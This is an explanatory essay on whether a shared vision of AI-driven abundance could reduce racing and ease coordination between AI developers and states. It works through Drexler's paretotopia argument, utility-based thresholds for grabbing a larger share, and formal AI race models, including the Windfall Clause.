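# Can a shared vision of AI abundance reduce racing and ease coordination?

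## What an abundance vision is and what it is supposed to do

An abundance vision describes a future in which technology has multiplied total resources many times over. People have imagined such futures for centuries, but some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that a believable abundance vision could make the race to build AI less dangerous. Companies and governments are competing to build AI that outperforms human experts at almost everything, and the competition is dangerous because whoever stops to take care may lose. These writers argue that if rivals expect to share a vast gain, each has less reason to race or fight for a bigger portion, and more reason to avoid anything that might lose it for everyone.

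Dividing a fixed total is zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. When two heirs split a field, every acre for one is an acre less for the other. Growth makes possible a Pareto improvement (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. For example, if the field's yield doubles and each heir keeps the old harvest plus half of the extra, both are better off.

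In a race, each developer gains by finishing first and can speed up by taking less care, as when a company skips a month of safety tests to launch before its rival. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) described how a race to build superintelligence, AI whose general abilities greatly exceed those of humans, could lead developers to spend less on safety research, resist delays for testing and give up methods of control that would slow their systems down. They treat this as a problem of efficiency, alongside wasted resources and missed chances to cooperate. Racing can leave both developers worse off than if they had both held back.

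The end state is the world a vision describes after the change to advanced AI is complete, for example one with no poverty and very little disease. The interim is the period between now and then, when AI is advancing and nobody has settled who holds power over it. It would include years when several companies are close to superintelligence and their governments are considering whether to take over. Racing happens in the interim. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the online forum of the effective altruism movement (AGI is artificial general intelligence), calls this period the "dangerous window" and criticizes most visions for skipping it and describing only the end state.

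### Paretotopia

The fullest version of the argument comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his 1980s writing on nanotechnology who later turned to AI strategy. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if total resources grew a thousandfold. He drew a chart with one party's holdings on each axis and labeled the region where all parties gain greatly "Paretotopia". He said poverty could end even if relative wealth stayed the same. In his example, which he told the audience was serious, billionaires would build starships and the global poor, still at the bottom, would have only orbital spacecraft. He wanted policies that the US military, the Communist Party of China, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, and he thought that in such a future fighting over resources in the South China Sea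 would look absurd.

Drexler returned to the idea in August 2024 with an essay of the same title in his online series, *AI Prospects*. The 2024 *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* defines paretotopian outcomes as reachable futures that would be "strongly preferred by a wide range of actors today", in which (almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one worse off, than they are now.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis from about January 2026, is more guarded. He writes that the prospect of abundance "can't eliminate competition", though it can weaken the incentive to gamble with everyone's survival. He adds, "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He touched on security in the 2018 talk but mostly set it aside. In the 2026 framework, abundance is one of several components, along with uncertainty about who would win a race, ways to check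 what rivals are doing, and weapons that can defend without threatening.

Drexler's definition uses "almost everyone" because a strict Pareto test would let anyone who stood to lose veto a change, and nearly every large change has losers. Even a free bridge hurts the owner of a toll bridge beside it. But "almost everyone" can leave out a few people who matter a great deal. These might include a ruler whose position depends on other people's weakness, or the head of a company that is about to win the race. A future could then meet Drexler's definition and still face opposition from the people best able to block it.

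It is also generous to assume that parties will judge outcomes "compared to the current state". Someone who expects to win a race will compare a negotiated future with victory, and may not care much how it compares with the present. A deal could leave every party far richer than today and still look to the leader like a concession. Rivals can also both want paretotopia but want different versions of it, because after a thousandfold expansion either side could hold only 10% of everything and still be well ahead of where it started.

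Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that any scenario of great technological power would deeply disrupt human affairs. He therefore calls it a moot point, in practice, whether a realistic future as a whole is better than the present. He thinks the effect on incentives would remain. He may be right, but this doubt makes "strongly preferred" harder to define than the chart suggests.

### Forecast, ideal or tool

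An abundance vision may simply be a forecast, to be judged by whether it comes true. Foresight Institute's *After AGI* (2026), a workshop announcement, collects the best-known examples from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic envisions a century of biological progress in a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI describes massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind forecasts radical abundance and an end to all disease.

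A vision can also be a moral ideal, which we judge by whether we would be right to want it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that many of the utopias proposed since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian. He still thinks society needs a "north star", but he proposes a waystation instead of a destination. His proposal is for people who already want the future to go well for everybody and need help setting priorities.

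Drexler instead describes a future in order to change what rivals choose now, including rivals who want to win. He calls the method conditional analysis, which means assuming success and working backwards to what it would require. "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options", he writes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, takes a similar view in *How and why to read Drexler on AI*. He thinks Drexler is trying to make readers aware of what AI systems they could build, and is not quite predicting how people will build them or prescribing how they should. He describes Drexler's strategy as a kind of judo, in which one shapes circumstances so that powerful actors push towards good outcomes for their own reasons.

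Only this third use is a claim about how rivals behave, and it needs its own kind of evidence. An abundance forecast could prove exactly right without slowing a race, and could even speed one up.

In practice the uses overlap. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a long scenario from July 2026, comes from the same research group as the forecast *AI 2027*, but the group calls the new one "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, treats abundance as a reason to go slower. He told the news site Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers", and that anyone who wants the growth and abundance has to avoid the risks. An essay from the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures also promises "a future of unparalleled abundance", but it names losing the AI race to hostile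 states as a real risk and dismisses the risk of "sentient AI". The two describe similar futures and give nearly opposite advice, so the decision to slow down or race must depend on a good deal besides the vision.

### The argument in six links

For a vision to end a race through an agreement, all of the following have to happen, though Drexler does not present his case as a numbered list.

1. The total of resources grows enormously.
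2. A larger share of that total is then worth little extra.
3. So racing and conflict pay less.
4. Decision-makers on all sides come to believe this, and know that the others do.
5. They agree on a division, and on who holds power until it arrives.
6. The agreement holds.

Each link can fail on its own. The first could fail because the total grows without leaving anyone richer, as the economist Robin Hanson argues in a passage quoted in *Iterate the Game*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. So income growth has to slow. Some groups will go on having many children regardless, and income per head then falls to near subsistence. This is a worry about the very long run, and Hanson grants that strong central controls could prevent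 it. Still, link 1 has to mean resources for each party, since a huge total doesn't guarantee that.

Link 2 assumes that the more someone has, the less they care about a given extra amount. This is plausible for food and houses, but much less so for positional goods such as rank or power over others, whose value lies in having more of them than other people do. Drexler thinks that vast wealth would make differences in status somewhat less painful, since large gaps between rich and poor can coexist with high living standards for all. He calls power over others "problematic" and leaves it to a wider discussion of security.

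The third link could fail even if the second held, because people fight about other things. Drexler acknowledges that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear now overlie the old struggle for land, and that the effects of competition for resources would "persist indefinitely" even if the competition vanished completely. Growth and racing can also occur together. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning exercise, includes a world with substantial economic growth in which developers neglect safety because they are racing. The scenario is not proof, and its growth is far short of a thousandfold, but officials evidently considered the combination coherent.

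Link 4 requires governments to accept the argument and to believe that their rivals accept it too. A government might accept the whole argument and keep racing because it thinks its rival does not. This is why Drexler, in 2018, wanted a situation with "everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that moving towards paretotopia would be good. Even getting governments to accept the argument is hard. Drexler produced the 2026 synthesis by having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarise his essays and then editing the result. Several commenters under Cotton-Barratt's guide found the synthesis so vague as to be unreadable, and Cotton-Barratt softened his advice to start with it. A handful of forum comments is weak evidence, but the commenters were interested in AI strategy, and officials in a defence ministry may be less patient.

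The fifth link concerns the interim. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position just before abundance arrives. Rivals who fully believe in the abundance might scramble hardest, if they think whoever is ahead at that moment will set the terms permanently. The sixth link concerns agreements, which can collapse when one side can profit by breaking them. To prevent this, Drexler thinks each side would need confidence that its defences work and that nobody else is poised to strike. Abundance alone provides neither kind of confidence, though he expects the same AI that creates the wealth to help build both.

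If each of the six links had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about a quarter of the time. The 80% is only illustrative and may be too high. But the chain can do some good even if it is never completed. Rivals who reached link 4 and never signed anything might still take fewer risks than they otherwise would, and in his 2024 article Drexler promises only reduced incentives for conflict.

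### Two verdicts

Drexler writes that "changes in perceived options can change perceived interests." On this view, a party's interests depend partly on what it believes is possible. A state that thinks there is a fixed amount to divide will see its interest as getting the larger share. If the same state comes to believe that the amount could grow a thousandfold, and that a fight might destroy it, its interest becomes making sure that the growth happens. This change doesn't require anyone to become kinder. The introduction to *AI Prospects* expresses the same hope that understanding the options could align interests that now seem opposed.

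*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* takes the other view, that abundance visions win agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. It directs this criticism at the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus, its name for the general terms in which most heads of leading AI companies describe a good future. Almost everyone favours curing cancer, so a company or government can agree to that goal without giving anything up or settling who controls the AI that finds the cure and what they may do with it afterwards. The survey is more favourable to Drexler's argument, which it groups with proposals for cheap AI-assisted bargaining and for technology that favours defence, and it argues that the three would reinforce one another. Its objection in this case is that there is no account of how to get there from the present.

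Both verdicts could be right about different people, but they imply different behaviour. If visions change what leaders see as their interests, leaders who accept one should become more willing to tolerate a delay, an inspection or a limit on their own power in the meantime. If visions mostly hide the dispute, the same leaders will praise the end state but reject those terms.

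## How a much larger total changes the value of a larger share

Drexler's model has two parties, A and B, who each start with 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total grows to 1.5, an even split gives each party 0.75. But if A takes 90%, A has 1.35 and B has 0.15, less than a third of what B started with. If the total grows to 1,000, an even split gives each party 500, and if A takes 90%, B still has 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

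In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler pointed out that the size of the total determines which of two kinds of greed is worse for the other party. When the total is 1.5, B would rather see A take all of the growth, which leaves B with its original 0.5, than take 90% of everything, which leaves B with 0.15. When the total is 1,000, B much prefers that A take 90% of everything, because B then gets 100 instead of 0.5. So the weaker party has less to fear from a lopsided deal, at least in material terms, but this doesn't yet explain why A should settle for half.

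### What the larger share is worth

To explain that, Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party with resources *c* has utility ln *c*, the natural logarithm of *c*.

If utility is logarithmic, having 90% of the total instead of 50% is worth the same extra amount however large the total grows. For a total of *T*, the gain is ln(0.9*T*) − ln(0.5*T*) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether *T* is 1.5 or 1,000. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims in a footnote that the marginal utility of capturing a greater share "diminishes", which isn't literally true of logarithmic utility. The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is closer to correct when it calls the difference "relatively small".

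A larger total increases the gain that a party puts at risk by trying to grab a larger share. An even split of 1.5 raises A from 0.5 to 0.75, which is worth ln 1.5, or 0.41, less than the extra 0.59 from a successful grab. An even split of 1,000 is worth ln 1,000, or 6.91, while a successful grab still adds only 0.59, less than a tenth as much.

Drexler's model implies how confident a party should be before it tries to take more, though he gives no figure. Suppose growth would raise the total from 1 to *T*, and A can either have an even split for certain or try to grab 90%. If the grab fails, the growth never happens and A still has its original 0.5. Relative to A's starting position, sharing is worth ln *T* and a successful grab is worth ln(1.8*T*). If *p* is the chance of success, A should attempt the grab only when *p* is greater than ln *T* ÷ ln(1.8*T*). When the total is 1.5, that threshold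 is 41%, so A should try even if it is slightly more likely to fail than succeed. The threshold rises to 92% when the total is 1,000.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of utility. The table shows the chance of success that would justify a grab under three assumptions.

| New total (starting from 1) | Linear utility (*c*) | Logarithmic utility (ln *c*) | Faster-falling utility (−1/*c*) |
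|---|---|---|---|
| 1.035 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| 2 | 38% | 54% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |

A party with linear utility values every extra unit as much as the last. For such a party, abundance raises the threshold from 29% to 56%, but further growth does not raise it any higher. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* therefore slightly overstates the case when it warns that abundance no longer dampens conflict if utility is linear.

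With the faster-falling utility, −1/*c*, doubling from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 unit of well-being, while doubling from 500 to 1,000 adds only 0.001. The extra value of the larger share does shrink towards zero here, from 0.59 when the total is 1.5 to 0.0009 when the total is 1,000. At the larger total, a party with this utility would have almost no reason to fight over the division.

The result also depends on what happens when a grab fails. If failure also destroys nine-tenths of what A has today, the logarithmic thresholds become 82% for a total of 1.5 and 94% for a total of 1,000. Most of the deterrence then comes from fear of ruin, and abundance adds only a little. The result is worse for Drexler's argument if the growth happens whoever wins and the loser gets the 10% share. The threshold is then ln 5 ÷ ln 9, or 73%, and *T* cancels out again, so A should be as willing to gamble over a total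 of 1,000 as over a total of 1.5.

Under logarithmic utility, abundance discourages a grab for a larger share only if the struggle could destroy the growth, or at least the loser's part in it. Drexler describes the danger as losing the expansion altogether. Whether a government or company sees the danger this way depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. Writers on AI races call this enmity.

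### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler isn't fully satisfied with logarithmic utility either. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year to spend. Under logarithmic utility, an increase to $200,000 is worth as much to this person as receiving a fortune of $200 million rather than $100 million, but Drexler thinks most people would care far more about the increase. He concludes that people judge gains from their current position, from which the difference between two enormous fortunes looks small.

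The −1/*c* curve gives the same answer without any assumption about what the person is used to, since it makes the second doubling worth exactly a thousandth of the first. The two explanations lead to different predictions once people have the first $100 million. If people simply have less use for more money, they will still care little about the second $100 million. If how much they want more depends on what they are used to, then people who have grown used to $100 million may want the next $100 million quite badly.

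The whole argument depends on a condition in the same footnote, that decision-makers face "what is in effect a single-step decision" about outcomes that greatly expand total resources. Drexler warns that a series of incremental decisions is different, and the table shows how much. He puts typical world growth at around 3.5% a year, which corresponds to the top row. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. If the parties settled the division once for the full 200 years, they would need a 92% chance of success to justify a grab. If they bargained again every year, with only that year's growth at stake, a 5.5% chance would be enough each time.

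Fast growth discourages gambling less when the parties decide again each year. If AI doubled the total every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, but each yearly decision would have a threshold of only 54%. Getting richer doesn't make the parties less willing to gamble either, because under all three utilities in the table, the threshold for a given percentage of growth is the same at every level of wealth. A party already 500 times richer than today has as much reason to gamble over the next doubling as it had over the first. A larger share won early may also carry over into every later round, which would make gambling early even more attractive.

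The argument therefore depends on how the total grows as well as how large it becomes. Two parties with unchanged tastes could reach the same thousandfold total by different routes and face very different incentives along the way. They may face something like Drexler's single decision if the change comes in one visible jump. But if it comes through a long series of budgets, product launches and export rules, each with a small stake, the old incentives apply every time.

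Slow growth doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, though, because the threshold depends on how much each decision puts at stake. If a failed grab loses only one year's growth, the threshold is low. But if a failed grab this year could start a war that ends growth for good, this year's decision puts the whole expansion at risk, even if the economy is growing at only 3.5%. The parties would still have to look that far ahead. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that his result comes from a decision horizon that spans the whole change, and he acknowledged that this is "historically not what we have seen". A minister who expects to leave office in three years may not look that far ahead, and may therefore underestimate the stakes.

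### How many people have a point at which they have enough

In "The strategic picture", a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom applies the argument to the whole observable universe. He notes that if the universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one galaxy for every person alive. He thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of owning a billion. He calls such preferences resource-satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can largely satisfy them. People with these preferences mainly need to avoid being left out, so a deal that guarantees everyone a small fraction should appeal to their self-interest.

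Some survey evidence suggests that ordinary wants have a limit. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make the respondent the richest person in the world at the time. Fewer than 25% chose the maximum, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article from CUSP, a research centre for sustainable prosperity. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*

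A thousandfold expansion would go well beyond that. Bostrom and colleagues put world output in 2017 at about $17,000 a person, adjusted for price differences. A thousand times as much, divided evenly, would give each person $17 million a year, which is more than most of the respondents wanted for a lifetime.

But the survey's respondents were members of the public, not generals or founders of AI companies, and the question was about private money. People who have spent decades competing for the top position may well be unusual in how much they want. Bain and Bongiorno found people with unlimited wants in every country, though always in a minority, and a few such people are enough for a race if they are in charge. Answers to a hypothetical question may also understate what people would want once they were used to having $10 million.

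Drexler gives two further reasons for optimism. Some desires can be fully satisfied, so the value of further gains falls faster than a logarithm implies. And more of what people value may consist of information, such as designs or software, which one party can use without taking it from another.

Bostrom is more cautious. Future technology, he writes, could put things on sale that no amount of money buys today. A billionaire whose mind ran on a computer could buy a thousand times as much computing power as a millionaire, and perhaps a thousand times as much experienced life, whereas billionaires now do not live a thousand times longer than millionaires. The comparison with today's rich, who run out of things to buy after the fourth or fifth house, would then no longer hold.

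He doesn't think this makes people indifferent to risk. Physics limits how far resources can extend a single continuous life. He also expects most people to choose 2,000 extra years for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble offers more years on average.

### The wants that are left over

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that once people have satisfied the wants that take few resources, they will spend additional resources on wants that take many more or can never be fully satisfied. Those wants could be generous, but they needn't be. Someone might want 2,000 copies of themselves living in bliss twice as much as 1,000 copies, or collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. The world's billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their wealth could be expected to earn, which Forethought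 treats as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more altruistic.

This is a serious problem for Drexler's calculation, because a want too small to notice now could dominate later. Suppose A's utility is ln *c* plus 0.01*c*. The second term represents an ambition that never runs out, and at A's starting position it accounts for only half a percent of the value of an extra unit. When the total is 1.5, the second term leaves A's threshold for a grab at 41%. When the total is 1,000, it lowers the threshold from 92% to 72%. At a total of a million, the threshold is down to 56%, the same as for a party with linear utility. Past some point, further growth makes A more willing to gamble. The 0.01 is invented, but any positive number would eventually have the same effect.

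Some moral views value resources linearly. Bostrom notes that for a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one. This holds even if each individual benefits less and less from additional resources. A contributor to *Superintelligence 25*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, argued that such a view would then recommend creating more individuals until there is no longer so much to go around.

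Abundance can still protect other people from actors like these. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of output would provide everyone with $40,000 a year. An actor with limitless ambitions who cared about other people even slightly could afford this. They therefore argue that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They call this slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity. It would make defeat less terrible for everyone who wants an ordinary good life, but it wouldn't stop two limitless actors from fighting over the other 95%.

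### Rank, power and sacred claims

The desire to be ahead of other people is the one most likely to survive abundance. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected living standards to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought people's absolute needs might soon be met. But he wrote that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living. His forecast also assumed that there would be no important wars, whereas Drexler hopes that the prospect of abundance will itself help to prevent war.

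As Bostrom observes, no amount of resources will let several people all be first on the *Forbes* rich list. In the two-party model, someone who cares only about rank gains nothing from an even split, since they had half before and have half afterwards. If a failed grab puts them back at half, any chance of success justifies trying, whatever the size of the total. Only the risk of ending up lower would hold them back. Hardly anyone cares only about rank, but the more someone cares about it, the less a larger total will change what they do.

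Bostrom and colleagues think that for most people the value of additional power falls quickly. A typical person would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If so, a settlement that gave everyone secure control over their own affairs would satisfy most people's desire for power. It would not satisfy people who want power over others, and politics and business probably attract a disproportionate number of them.

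Drexler concedes that power over others is a problem for his argument. In the 2018 talk, he said that preserving people's relative status while reducing oppression is harder than ending poverty. His explanation was that people object to others having great wealth because the wealthy tend to use it at other people's expense. That is plausible for people at the bottom, but it does little to explain what would satisfy someone at the top who enjoys being obeyed.

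Sacred claims fail to fit the model for a different reason: the thing in dispute does not grow. If two groups claim the same holy site, there is still only one site after a thousandfold increase in wealth. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that the standard answer is a lottery, but that supporters of the idea have not worked out how to set one up or enforce the result. A rich world could offer the losing side enormous compensation, but people who regard a place as sacred may take the offer as an insult, a reaction psychologists have studied in experiments.

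### Resources as security

A state can also want a larger share for security rather than out of greed. If resources can be turned into weapons, a government has to care about how much it has compared with its rival, and 100 units offer little security when the rival has 900. Drexler replies that a country is threatened by what others do with their resources, not necessarily by how much they own. He thinks defensive stability, in which each side can protect itself without threatening the others, is possible even when one side is far richer. If he is right, a state could safely accept the smaller share; otherwise, its utility depends on how its resources compare with its rival's.

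The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about what happens to ordinary people once governments and companies no longer need their labour, argues that abundance would soften the effects of competition. People could lose influence and live through considerable turmoil while remaining alive and comfortable, which the essays count as a real benefit. But they argue that neither competitive pressure nor greed has an "intrinsic stopping point", and they point out that geopolitical tension has risen recently even though the world is richer than ever.

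That example is a weaker objection to Drexler than it looks, because the world's present wealth arrived in small yearly steps, and he agrees that such growth makes little difference. The essays draw a better argument from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, which holds that states have to organise themselves in ways that can survive competition with other states, and that technology determines which ways those are. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite of charioteers, who then dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

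On this view, it may not matter much whether a government would be content with half, because if its rival puts everything into military strength, it has to do the same or fall behind. A new technology could make better societies possible and still leave people worse off if the most competitive arrangement it allows is harsh. The Intelligence Curse suggests, hopefully, that new coordination tools might let countries escape this pressure, but predicts that AI will start replacing workers before such tools are ready.

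The essays also warn against relying on any arrangement in which you have no power, however comfortable it is. That warning applies to B in the two-party model. With 100 units, B is two hundred times richer than today, but A has nine times as much as B. Unless something stops A from using that advantage against B, B keeps its 100 units only as long as A allows.

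## How a larger or shared prize changes an AI race

In the calculations so far, the danger came from one party trying to take more than its half. An AI race can end in disaster even if nobody tries this, because developers may give up caution to stay ahead. How much they give up depends partly on how much each would mind coming second, which a vision of abundance might change.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

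Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

### How enmity limits the leader's safety

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

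The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.1. Winning that way would be worth 0.1 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.2). If the leader tried a safety level of 0.3, the runner-up could win at 0.2 and would prefer that to the 0.15 it would get by losing. But if enmity is 0.1, the same lead allows the leader complete safety. The runner-up could still win by accepting a 10% risk of disaster, but it would gain nothing.

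The effect is also large on average. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formula gives a 67% risk of disaster when enmity is 1, 42% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.1. More teams raise the risk in this version of the model. At an enmity of 0.5, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. An abundance vision is an attempt at the last. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more openness between rivals can raise the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 42% if every team knows them all. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win. Drexler mainly wants openness about weapons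 rather than about progress in AI, but the two may be hard to separate.

### What abundance does to enmity

Armstrong and colleagues take enmity as given, without examining how it depends on the size of the prize. This illustration, which is not from their paper, combines their model with Drexler's assumption of logarithmic utility. Each party starts with 0.5, and a disaster leaves it with 0.001, a loss of 99.8%. Enmity is then the well-being a party loses by coming second instead of first, divided by the well-being it loses if its victory turns into a disaster.

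Suppose the winner takes 90% and the loser 10%. When the total is 1.5, enmity is ln 9 ÷ ln 1,350, or about 0.30. When the total is 1,000, it is ln 9 ÷ ln 900,000, or about 0.16. The loss from coming second is the same at either total, but the loss from a disaster is greater when the total is larger. The table also shows the leader's safety if its lead is 0.1.

| Split between winner and loser | Enmity, total of 1.5 | Leader's safety | Enmity, total of 1,000 | Leader's safety |
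|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Abundance helps, but how the prize is divided matters more than its total size. With a total of 1.5, a winner's share of about two-thirds is enough for almost complete safety. If the winner takes 90%, the total would have to grow almost four-million-fold to have the same effect.

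Abundance can also make the race worse. In the table, the loser's holdings grow along with the total. Suppose instead that the loser keeps its original 0.5 and the winner takes everything else. As the total grows from 1.5 to 1,000, enmity then rises from 0.10 to 0.55, which lowers the leader's safety from almost 1 to 0.18. The loser is no poorer, but it has missed a much larger prize. A vision of vast wealth could therefore speed up a race if it doesn't include a believable share for the loser.

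These figures are only as reliable as the assumption of logarithmic utility. With linear utility and a 90/10 split, enmity is 0.89 at both totals, so greater abundance doesn't reduce it. A government that expects a victorious rival to destroy or subjugate it would have an enmity close to 1, however rich the world became.

The runner-up's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits how safe the leader can be. A leader who wants time for precautions therefore has a selfish reason to offer the runner-up a good share of the prize. The runner-up would then have less to fear from losing and be less likely to cut corners, but only if it believes the offer.

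### A promise to share the winnings

The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, would have AI developers promise in advance to give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the 2016 race model, with the winner giving away a fraction *t* of the prize. Firms may not like where the money goes, so each has a "donation enmity" *d*, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The promise multiplies enmity between the firms by (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *td*).

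Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. A promise to give away half the prize to causes that every firm fully supports halves enmity and doubles the leader's safety, from 0.2 to 0.4. Complete safety requires giving away 80% of the prize, or 87% if firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. If they consider the donations just as bad as a disaster, the promise has no effect on safety.

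Firms can gain from giving up profits in this way. Take two firms with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, and suppose the winner gives 80% of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.4. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 27%. The winner keeps less of the prize, but the prize is much more likely to exist, so each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.43.

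Bova and colleagues model a windfall clause, in which AI firms promise to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits to good causes. They find that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. If firms make the promise before a clear leader emerges, it can in theory guarantee complete safety while leaving every firm better off. In their model, firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

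The promise also reduces the value of success by the same proportion for the winner and the loser, which doesn't change how the firms behave. If success becomes twice as valuable to everyone and a disaster is still worth nothing, the teams choose the same safety levels. A larger total reduced enmity in the earlier illustration only because it made a disaster worse compared with coming second.

The main weakness is that the firms in the model always keep their promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. They also assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so one holdout can block it.

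### Whether a bigger prize speeds up the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race, when two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Its value is *V*, and it is safe with probability *p*. A disaster costs each player *D*, and deploying costs the leader *I*. The follower receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

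- Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Both players face the same expected harm from a disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*p*], however bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. Each player would then rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 2. But if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deploying is better than nobody deploying only if the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody had, because they think their rival will otherwise expose them to the same danger.

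A bigger prize speeds up this race by raising *V* above the point at which leading is worthwhile, while sharing the prize slows it down. In the same example, the prize has to exceed 10 for leading to be worthwhile if the follower gets 40%, and 100 if the follower gets 49%. With an even split, nobody has a reason to go first. But these players value every unit equally, so a larger prize must be divided more equally to remove the incentive to lead. For a prize of 1,000, the follower would need 49.9%. Under logarithmic utility, the size of a large prize would mostly stop affecting the choice to lead, which would depend on how the prize is divided.

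Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting gives a player no protection. That is plausible if a rival is about to deploy regardless, but less so years earlier, when both sides might still hold back. Tan contrasts this result with a model in which players choose before the race begins, and a large enough shared danger can sustain cooperation. An abundance vision may therefore be more likely to work early on.

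Tan also considers players who each believe they are the safer developer. This belief raises the value of leading by the loss from a disaster multiplied by how much more likely the player thinks its own AGI is to be safe. If the loss is 100 and the player thinks its AGI is five percentage points more likely to be safe, leading is worth 5 more. In this case, greater fear of disaster speeds up the race, and sharing the prize doesn't remove the motive.

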